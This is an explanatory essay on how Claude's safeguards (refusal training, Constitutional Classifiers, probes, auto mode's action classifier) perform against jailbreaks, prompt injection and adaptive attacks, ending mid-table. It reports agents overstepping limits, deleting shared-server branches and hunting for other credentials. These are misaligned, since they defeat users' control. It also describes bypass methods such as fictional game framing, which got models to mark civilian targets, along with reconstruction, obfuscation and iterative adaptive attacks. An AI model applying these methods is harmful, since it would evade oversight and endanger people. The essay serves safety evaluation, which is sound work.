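# How Claude's refusals and agent guardrails hold up against attacks they were not designed for

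## What the safeguards are and what counts as an attack outside their design

AI assistants such as Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, can write software, explain chemistry and answer questions on most subjects. When users connect them to tools, they can also run commands, browse websites and send messages, and are then called agents. People could misuse some of these abilities to cause harm, so developers add safeguards, or guardrails, meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Other people look for ways around these safeguards. Developers test them against collections of attacks and publish how many got through, but these tests can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

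### The layers around a deployed assistant

Several mechanisms protect a deployed assistant at once, and they work from different information.

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safeguards staff working on this with the people who fine-tune the model. Because the same network produces both refusals and answers, a refusal can take the whole conversation into account and come before any harmful text is written. This is also a weakness, because the network has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a family of attacks that exploit the conflict between the two.

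A safety classifier is a separate automated check that reads the model's input, output, or both, and blocks what it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) put one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. The successor system, in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, runs a low-compute probe over the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier that reads the question and answer together. Anthropic made the change because an answer in code looks much more innocent on its own than beside the question that set up the code.

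Classifiers cover only chosen subjects. For Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as writing exploits, which security professionals do legitimately but which looks the same when a criminal asks for it. It lets many low-risk requests through but deliberately blocks a large fraction as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous requests get past the classifiers. It does not intend to block plainly benign work, though some of that falls into the margin too. These classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no malware.

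Agents need a further layer, because an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each risky command. In auto mode, the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026, a classifier takes over that approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks:

- A probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If something looks like an attempt at hijacking, the probe adds a warning, and the agent still receives the content.
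- A transcript classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and can block an action before it runs. It receives neither the agent's own explanations nor the material that the agent has read, so a persuasive agent cannot talk it round and hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly.

Under the second arrangement, if an agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the job's number from a real query or made it up. The classifier also does not check file reads, searches or edits inside the project folder.

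Access controls check a user's identity and ignore content. Under Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some customers may use models whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict, after staff have manually vetted the organisation. This vetting keeps strangers from using the less restricted models but does little to stop someone who has stolen a vetted customer's credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports theft of enterprise credentials as one form of misuse.

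The last layer is review of usage after the fact. It cannot recall an answer already given, but it can stop the next attempt, because the developer can close an account or adjust the classifiers. Anthropic says it can often adjust them in one to ten days. An offline classifier does not have to reply within moments, so it can be larger and slower than one that runs during the conversation, and it can compare sessions. Anthropic began to keep data for 30 days with Fable 5 because the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over sessions and accounts.

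### Two different attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its rules. For example, a teacher tells a quiz assistant to keep the answers secret, but a pupil gets them by asking for a scene in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from material the agent reads while working for the user. For example, a traveller asks an agent to compare hotels from their websites, and the agent ranks one hotel first because its owner added a line to his page telling AI agents to do so. The traveller has done nothing wrong and may never learn the reason for the ranking. *Insights into AI Agent Security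 from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, also calls this agent hijacking. In serious cases, the agent sends out private data or runs malicious code.

A jailbreaker only needs to type to the model, whereas an indirect prompt injector needs to change some resource that the model will read. NIST also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions override the application designer's.

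A safeguard against one of these attackers may do nothing about the other. Auto mode's transcript classifier judges an action largely by whether the user authorised it. That standard is sensible against a hijacker but close to useless against a malicious user, who can simply give the authorisation. Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action (overeager help, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model), and a user with bad intentions is not among them. The classifier should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that the user can leave auto mode or run the command personally. A good result against hijacking is therefore no evidence about how well the safeguard prevents misuse.

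### The design set and the distance from it

A safeguard's design set is the attacks, harms and settings that its developer used to train, tune or select it. Selection counts because a developer who builds five versions and ships the one with the best benchmark score has fitted the safeguard to that benchmark, even if no benchmark item was in the training data.

Attacks from outside the design set work through a known mechanism, which NIST calls mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text and its refusals from a much smaller one, so it can understand and answer some inputs that it has never learned to decline. A request in an uncommon language can be one of these.

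An attack counts as a bypass only if it obtains something the safeguard should have stopped. If Fable 5 explains a historical vulnerability, that is not a bypass, because Anthropic intended it to do so. It helps to sort actual bypasses into four grades, by how far they fall outside the safeguard's design.

The attack closest to what the safeguards were designed for is a new wording of a known technique, such as a familiar role-play with different characters. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) covers attacks that use decoy text to make a guard model judge the wrong passage. It reports that new decoys gave the attacker no advantage over a guard trained on older ones.

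The next category is a new technique, which works in a way the design set does not contain. Whether a technique is new depends on the safeguard. The same study included simple detectors built on a fixed list of English patterns. They stopped every attack from the known families but wrongly cleared about 23% of those from held-back families, nearly all because the attacker's labels were in other languages. A change of language was a new technique for those detectors, but it would be a new wording for a check that handles many languages. Attacks that recombine old parts are also harder to classify. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) assembles jailbreaks from small building blocks, so a jailbreak may be new even if every part of it is old. It seems safer to count such a combination as a new technique, because a safeguard that catches each part alone may still miss them together.

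The third grade is a new harm or a new surface, though the technique may be old. A surface is a setting where an agent acts, such as a browser, a code editor or a desktop. Anthropic built its 2025 weapons safeguards around projects that need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It says protection is lower where a little guidance would be enough, or where someone takes a different route to a weapon. As an example of a new surface, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, while the published safety data came from Claude Code alone.

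In the grade furthest from the safeguards' design, no single step looks harmful. An attacker can break a request into innocent-looking segments for the model to reassemble within one exchange, or spread the attack over a conversation. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a method Microsoft published in 2024, in which a series of ordinary questions drifts towards restricted content. The attacker can also split the pieces across separate sessions and accounts. More examples of harmful messages will not help a check that reads one message at a time, because none of the messages is harmful. The check has to cover more at once, which is why Anthropic's classifiers moved to whole exchanges and its monitoring to weeks of stored traffic. Even a developer who knows about this kind of attack may run checks too narrow to catch it.

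### Fixed, held-out and adaptive tests

A fixed suite, which many papers call static, is a set of attacks that testers write before the test and do not change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and adjusts the attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes static attacks as templates used without observing the deployed defence, and adaptive attacks as ones in which the attacker observes the outcome of each run and revises the injection.

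Before comparing two "adaptive" tests, a reader needs to know what the attackers could see and change, and how much computing power they had, because the term doesn't specify these. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's full internals, those who get scores with each answer, and those who get only the final text. They also insist on a large computing budget. The attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) may alter a pop-up and the look of pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence.

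A held-out suite is a fixed suite that the developer has not seen. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, using attacks it had optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, a model outside the reported comparison. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* calls testing with attacks adapted to a different target the transfer setting. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and then retested auto mode on a second set that Anthropic never had.

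The label "held-out" guarantees only the nearest grade, new wording. The developer cannot have tuned on those exact items but may well have tuned on similar ones. A held-out suite also tests new techniques if its writers withhold whole families of attack, and new harms or surfaces if they withhold those. Apollo's two sets came out of a single two-week pilot, so some overlap in technique is likely. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise calls 145 prompts novel because its researchers wrote them for the study, which by itself establishes only new wording.

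Whether an attack is new is a separate question from whether it adapts to the defence. A held-out suite might include a technique nobody has seen before, but never change its attacks when they fail. An adaptive attacker can succeed with existing techniques. Nasr and colleagues say they proposed no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas were enough when they tuned them to each defence.

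### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends heavily on that goal. In its first bounty programme for the classifiers, Anthropic counted a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a class of harmful requests, only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Counting each question separately could give a higher rate from the same conversations. ASR also doesn't measure how much a safeguard hinders everyone else, so one that blocked every request would get a perfect score of zero.

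Attackers can try again, and the same prompt may fail once and work later because a model's outputs vary. ASR at k attempts takes account of this. It is the share of attack goals achieved at least once within k attempts. If every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an adaptive attacker's later attempts should be better than the first ones.

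The two rates can differ widely. In a test of 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, 36 successes in 720 attempts give an ASR of 5%. If the successes fall on 36 different scenarios, ASR at ten attempts is 50%. If they fall on four scenarios that each succeed nine times out of ten, it is under 6%. In the first case the safeguard occasionally fails in half the scenarios, while in the second it has a few specific weaknesses that a developer might be able to fix.

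### From known attacks to unknown ones

In most of machine learning, a good score on unseen test items predicts good performance later because the later items come from the same source as the test. An attacker instead picks later items that work, so a safeguard's success against known attacks may not carry over to unknown ones. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), trained on plainly harmful requests with no jailbreaks among them, still rejected about 96% of attacks on average in fixed suites. Nasr and colleagues, attacking adaptively, got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These results are compatible, because a safeguard can block many techniques absent from its training and still fail against someone who keeps adjusting the attack.

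## Establishing what a safeguard was built to stop

Whether an attack is new depends on what the developer had already prepared for, and developers don't publish that as a single list. Anthropic leaves some details out of its classifier research on purpose, to protect the systems. An outsider has to piece the design set together from papers, engineering posts and lists of intended behaviour, and can get most of the way with five questions:

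- Which harms did the developer want the safeguard to catch, and which did it deliberately leave alone?
- Which attack techniques went into the training data, or into the tests that decided the settings?
- What does the safeguard get to read?
- On which models, products and actions does it run?
- Which version do the published figures describe?

### How Anthropic trained the Constitutional Classifiers

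Anthropic began with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary English for what to block and what to allow. (Claude's general rules of conduct are a separate document, also called a constitution.) In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful half covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on people who order restricted ones. The harmless half lists school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and gardening advice. It also lists phishing, ransomware, counterfeiting and planning an assassination, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical-weapons content.

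Anthropic turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model with no refusal training writes requests for every category, harmful and harmless, and answers them. Another model throws out any refusals that slip in.
2. Automated transformations multiply the examples. They translate and paraphrase requests, vary the application's standing instructions, add known jailbreak techniques and combine several of these changes.
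3. Anthropic fine-tunes a language model to make the input classifier, which reads the whole prompt. The training also teaches it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the code would hide.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes another model to make the output classifier, which updates its score after every token (a word or part of one). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once it passes a threshold, the answer stops.

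When Anthropic left out the examples generated from the harmless rules, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks, probably because they could no longer separate ordinary requests from dangerous ones well enough to work with a strict threshold.

Anthropic set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset without blocking too many ordinary requests. That dataset is therefore part of the design set, even though Anthropic also used it as a test.

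All this gives good reason to expect resistance to new wordings. Detection generally improved as Anthropic added transformations, training data and classifier size.

Protection against new techniques is less certain. The input classifier has to detect a harmful request disguised in a way it wasn't trained on, while the output classifier only has to recognise a dangerous answer, however the attacker got it. Anthropic also tested on 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training transformations, and the output classifier did better on these than on the familiar ones. Anthropic attributes this to the attacks being new only on the input side, and to the tendency of elaborate jailbreaks to spoil the model's answers in ways that look suspicious. A held-out test suite can therefore be new to one layer of a safeguard but not to another.

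The classifiers were not trained to stop new harms, so a chemical-weapons classifier that lets through a request for ransomware is working as Anthropic intended. The human testers used a chatbot and preset questions, so their results also give little information about agents.

When these classifiers block a tester's attack that involves expert chemistry, they may be reacting to the chemistry alone. They wrongly blocked about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier exam set.

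The paper describes two main systems, and its bounty result and low refusal rate come from different ones. For the bounty programme, Anthropic used classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and trained them partly on attacks that a language model had generated from descriptions of known jailbreaks. These classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, covered only chemical weapons, did not use the generated attacks and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

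### What the successor changed

In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the model reassembles a harmful request from harmless-looking pieces. In output obfuscation, the model replaces telling words with harmless ones, so its answer makes sense only when read with the question. Anthropic had anticipated the second kind and trained the input classifier against it, but some of these attacks still worked. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a safeguard stops a technique just because the developer trained against it.

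These disguises also make Claude's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Anthropic found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that reduce answer quality less.

The successor's exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then rereads it with each new batch of the answer. Paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as with the old pair of classifiers, but the new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

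Anthropic then brought the cost down by adding the cheap first stage. In the final version this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of Claude's activations at each token and turns it into a harm score. It costs almost nothing, since Claude has to compute the activations anyway. In a month of live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

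final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do. Here too the test data influenced the design, because Anthropic chose the weights for such combinations using the same red-team exchanges it scored them on. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably distorted the scores only slightly.

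The final system refused 0.05% of live traffic and needed 3.5% of the old system's computing power. Anthropic presents the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the version of the old design that Anthropic rebuilt for comparison refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the new architecture.

The redesign should help the system handle codes it has never seen, as long as the question that explains the code is in the same conversation. It doesn't help if an attacker spreads the work across several conversations, and the classifiers still cover only CBRN weapons. The probe also depends on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, so a different model needs its own probe, and I would expect a careful evaluator to want new test results for it.

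### Fable 5's cyber classifiers

For Fable 5, Anthropic has published a detailed list of the cybersecurity uses that its classifiers should and should not stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
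| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |
| Out of scope | Fraud without malware, cheating in games, solving captchas, web scraping, stealing from crypto wallets | Leave to other classifiers, or allow |

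Anthropic blocks two categories of use, prohibited and high-risk, and separates them by who benefits. Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders do engage in some of them. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they are authorised. A classifier that reads text can't verify either, so Anthropic blocks this work for security professionals too.

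Small differences can put an attack outside a safeguard's scope. A deceptive email falls under prohibited use if it delivers malware, but is out of scope for the cyber classifiers if it persuades the victim to make a bank transfer. A tester who gets Fable 5 to write the second kind of email has not found a flaw in those classifiers, though another safeguard may have failed.

Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow the rest because defenders need it. As those other models improve, the same request can change from high-risk to low-risk without any change to Fable 5. Test results on vulnerability finding should therefore be reported with their date and what other models could do at the time.

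The safety margin blocks any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. If an attacker rewords a request for an exploit to seem somewhat more innocent, the new version might get past a narrow margin, but a wide one would still block it. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which is a good reason to expect it to withstand small changes to known attacks.

A wide margin helps much less against an attack that makes dangerous work look exactly like debugging, because any threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also block debugging. The same is true when an attacker divides a project into parts that each belong in the benign row.

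The list covers harms but not the techniques in the training data. An evaluator can use it to check whether a harm was in the design set, but not whether a particular jailbreak was. Anthropic also says the classifiers may change in response to feedback, so the list can be relied on only for the version it came with.

### Auto mode's action classifier

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces permission requests, which had mostly stopped working as a safeguard. Users approved 93% of them, and Anthropic reports that users paid less attention as they received more requests.

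The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews only some tool calls before they run, although Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says that it reviews each one. According to the engineering post of March 2026, the classifier skips file reads and searches, project edits (which the user can review through version control) and actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode drops the broadest of these advance permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any command, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents (further agents to which the first one delegates work).

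The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter outputs yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same material, this time reasoning step by step, and clears most of the false alarms.

Anthropic tried other arrangements before it decided to withhold the agent's explanations and tool results from both stages. Including them made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceed their instructions, perhaps because the longer transcript let the agent's own framing influence it more. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

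The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. The classifier must judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository in use.

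Anthropic tuned this safeguard on cases from its own incident log in which Claude was trying to help and went too far. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it deleted branches on the shared server. In another, the agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials. The cases used to design the safeguard are therefore mostly overeager help and honest mistakes. The same block rules cover hijacking, but the main protection against it is that the classifier never reads the hostile text.

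That protection should hold against any new wording of an injection, and against many new techniques, provided that the attacker needs the agent to do something the rules forbid. It does not stop attacks that need no forbidden action. If the agent fell for the line the hotel owner planted on his website to get a better ranking, the classifier would not block the skewed recommendation, because making a recommendation breaks no rule. An attacker may also succeed where the user's instructions were vague. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

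Subagents needed a separate fix because a subagent sees the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic runs the classifier when the first agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare that task with what the user asked for. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

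After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. This also limits how many times a hijacked agent can try.

The March post describes an early version of auto mode. Before auto mode became the default in August, Anthropic had outside testers attack it and used their findings to strengthen it. Those attacks are now among the ones it was designed to stop, so repeating them will show only whether the repairs worked.

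### A harm that no classifier stopped

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which the American evaluation firm published on 17 November, is a case of missing coverage. Its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, gave 14 models three exercises, which CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) describes:

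- The models marked military targets in artificial drone images. These were nearly 200 views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and military vehicles but also civilians and ambulances.
- The models reported whether people were visible in an image. After a yes, they received an image of the same place after a strike.
- The models looked for military targets in real satellite images of Minab, an Iranian city where a school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

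Vals didn't ask the models to decide on strikes. The models usually refused such requests, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. The refusal training seems to have covered the decision to attack much better than the labelling that comes before it.

In *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they never encountered a classifier that kept them from getting a response. Any resistance they met came from the models themselves. The companies may still have had relevant monitoring, since the testers would not have seen a review done after the fact.

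Many models marked targets in the drone images when simply asked to. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one in 71% of its responses to plain requests. Other models did so far more often when Vals told them that the scene was part of a video game. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that this claim raised the rate from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

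I read these as two different failures. Opus 5.5 had hardly any safeguard to get around. GPT-6 Astra had one, but it failed against fictional framing, one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. The satellite test shows the same difference. The game claim made almost no difference to Opus 5.5, which marked the school in 22 of 32 trials without it and 23 of 32 with it. OpenAI's models never marked the school when asked plainly, but did so in up to 41% of cases with the claim, according to CNews.

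Opus 5.5 resisted in some settings, but a visual disguise could weaken that resistance. In one experiment, Vals restyled a fixed sequence of images to look like game graphics while keeping the details that matter for targeting. The model's refusal rate fell from about 90% to 20%. Safeguards that handle a false story in words may need separate testing on images.

The main measure is the share of responses with at least one marked target. It ignores accuracy, so correctly marking a tank counts the same as marking an ambulance. It also counts an outright refusal the same as an empty list, which might mean that the model saw no target. OpenAI's models often returned empty lists, but the jump to 92% suggests that GPT-6 Astra could usually find something to mark and had been withholding it. The study also doesn't show that these models could guide a drone in flight. Vals acknowledges that the models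 are slow and that drones carry little computing power. It considers the use of the models to label footage for training other targeting systems a nearer risk.

Anthropic's published rules of 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting software, as NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* points out. An evaluator who relied on those rules would have expected Claude to be less willing to pick targets. A usage policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't establish that any classifier is built to detect the forbidden use.

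Vals also found that Claude had become more willing to mark targets over time. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The researchers link this to the January 2026 version of Claude's general constitution, which they say lacks the earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the models probably differ in many other ways, including how well they read images, and comparing released models can't separate these causes.

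Vals told the companies on 1 November and held back publication for two weeks. One company, which Vals didn't name, called the problem among the most serious gaps in its protection. Anthropic's spokesperson said the examples broke its rules, and that the company had banned users for such behaviour, would continue to do so, and was developing more safeguards and tests. NDTV adds that Anthropic called the outcomes "not acceptable". OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence and was also working on safeguards against misuse involving drones. Vals recommended classifiers made for autonomous weapons and better training of the models. Once a developer builds such a classifier, the game claim will almost certainly be among its training examples, so repeating this study will no longer show how the model handles something its developer hadn't planned for.

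## Why a fixed attack suite understates the risk

Even a held-out suite only estimates how often a safeguard fails against attacks like the ones in it. An attacker needs only one attack that works, no matter how many others fail.

### The average attack and the best attack

Write s(a) for the probability that an attack a gets past a given safeguard. Testers with a fixed suite try a sample of attacks from some known distribution D and report the share that succeed. That share estimates

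average of s(a), over attacks a drawn from D

The attacker is looking for something else:

maximum of s(a), over all attacks a within the attacker's reach

If the suite is public, an attacker can start from its best attack, so the maximum success rate can't be lower than the suite's average, but it can be far higher. If one attack in 10,000 always works and the others never do, the average is 0.01% and the maximum is 100%. A developer who trains the safeguard on attacks like those in the suite may also lower the average without changing the maximum.

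According to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published attacks outnumber published defences partly because an attacker needs only one path through, while a defender has to block them all. Computer security has long planned for the worst case, usually assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

A small example shows how a perfect suite score can coexist with a likely break-in. Suppose a safeguard stops all 100 attacks in a suite, but each new variant that an attacker writes has a 1 in 500 chance of getting through. After 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

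1 − (499/500)^1,000 ≈ 86%

Even if the testers had drawn their 100 attacks from these same variants, they would still have seen no successes about 82% of the time, since (499/500)^100 ≈ 0.82.

If the tries aren't independent, the probability of at least one success can be higher or lower. A thousand variants may all fail if they share a feature the safeguard detects. But if the attacker learns enough from the first 100 failures to raise the chance per try to 1 in 50 for the next 100, the probability of at least one success in all 200 tries is about 89%, compared with 33% without learning.

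### Where the gap comes from

Suites collect attacks that people already know. Xu and colleagues find that most jailbreak methods still rely on strategies devised by humans, which tend to repeat the same patterns. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models write attacks during the test and compared a sample of them with six existing collections. The average text similarity was between 0.02 and 0.14, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some of the difference must come from subject matter, since their scenarios differ from those in the other collections. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with old ideas, so the attack missing from a suite may just be a version of an old trick adapted to a particular target.

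Developers also tune safeguards to public suites. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten publicly available guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. The other guards with published figures dropped by 6.5 to 45.6 points.

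These drops can partly reflect the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are ordinary requests that a guard should allow, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything scores misleadingly well on the public set. We can use the published totals to estimate roughly how each guard did on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard's drop changes little, since it still caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The drop for Google's ShieldGemma-9B shrinks from the reported 28 points to less than 10.

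The new prompts are also debatable. They were written for the study in styles expected to succeed, and one published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question that a guard should arguably allow. The sampling error of about 8 points is too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but the study can't establish whether the guard did worse because it had been trained on the public prompts or because it handles blunt requests better than professional-sounding ones.

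The study recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise. I would give generalisation less weight, because a small drop can come from a low starting point. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and a guard that answered at random would show no drop.

A fixed suite also gives the attacker no feedback. Jain and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker in a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that holds another user's password or a reviewer who must apply a score threshold to a conference paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, with five contests for each scenario and attacker-defender pairing, 945 in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's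 feedback. The defender started afresh each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Each percentage is the share of contests in which the defender had failed by that round. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, but the conference abstract from Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.

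A tester who stopped after one round would have called all three models almost perfectly safe. The table alone can't separate the effect of feedback from that of more attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no history won none. Opus was the attacker in 11 of those 13 wins and GPT-5.4 in only two, so the value of feedback seems to depend heavily on which model is attacking.

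Finally, a suite is usually too small to catch rare successes. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which people attacked defended agents, and every challenge had at least one winner. Yet when the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini with a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, about the same odds as in the example above.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

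The paper behind that competition, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add text around the input. Spotlighting uses markers to draw the model's attention to trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. RPO adds an instruction that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
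- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate detectors that look for malicious content.
- Hidden checks rely on something that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again.

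Nasr and colleagues tested these defenses with four kinds of attacker, three automated and one human. Each kind repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and builds its next attempts on the best ones. A gradient attacker uses the model's internals to choose better tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider this method unreliable for language models and used it only on RPO. A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that trains on its own successes and failures, here over 32 sessions of five tries for each target. A search attacker has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries.

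The reinforcement learning attacker had an attack success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it succeeded in every StruQ case tested. Its early attempts against Data Sentinel failed badly, and anyone who had stopped the test then would have reported a strong defence. The attacker then found a few attempts that partly worked, quickly refined them, and eventually got past Data Sentinel every time.

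Nasr and colleagues tested most of the agent defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated messages, bookings and files while injected text tries to divert it. AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack template, so the same defence can be tested against both a static attack and an adaptive one. Static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model, while the search attacker reached 96%. The table gives their results for the other defences on two base models.

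| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static → adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
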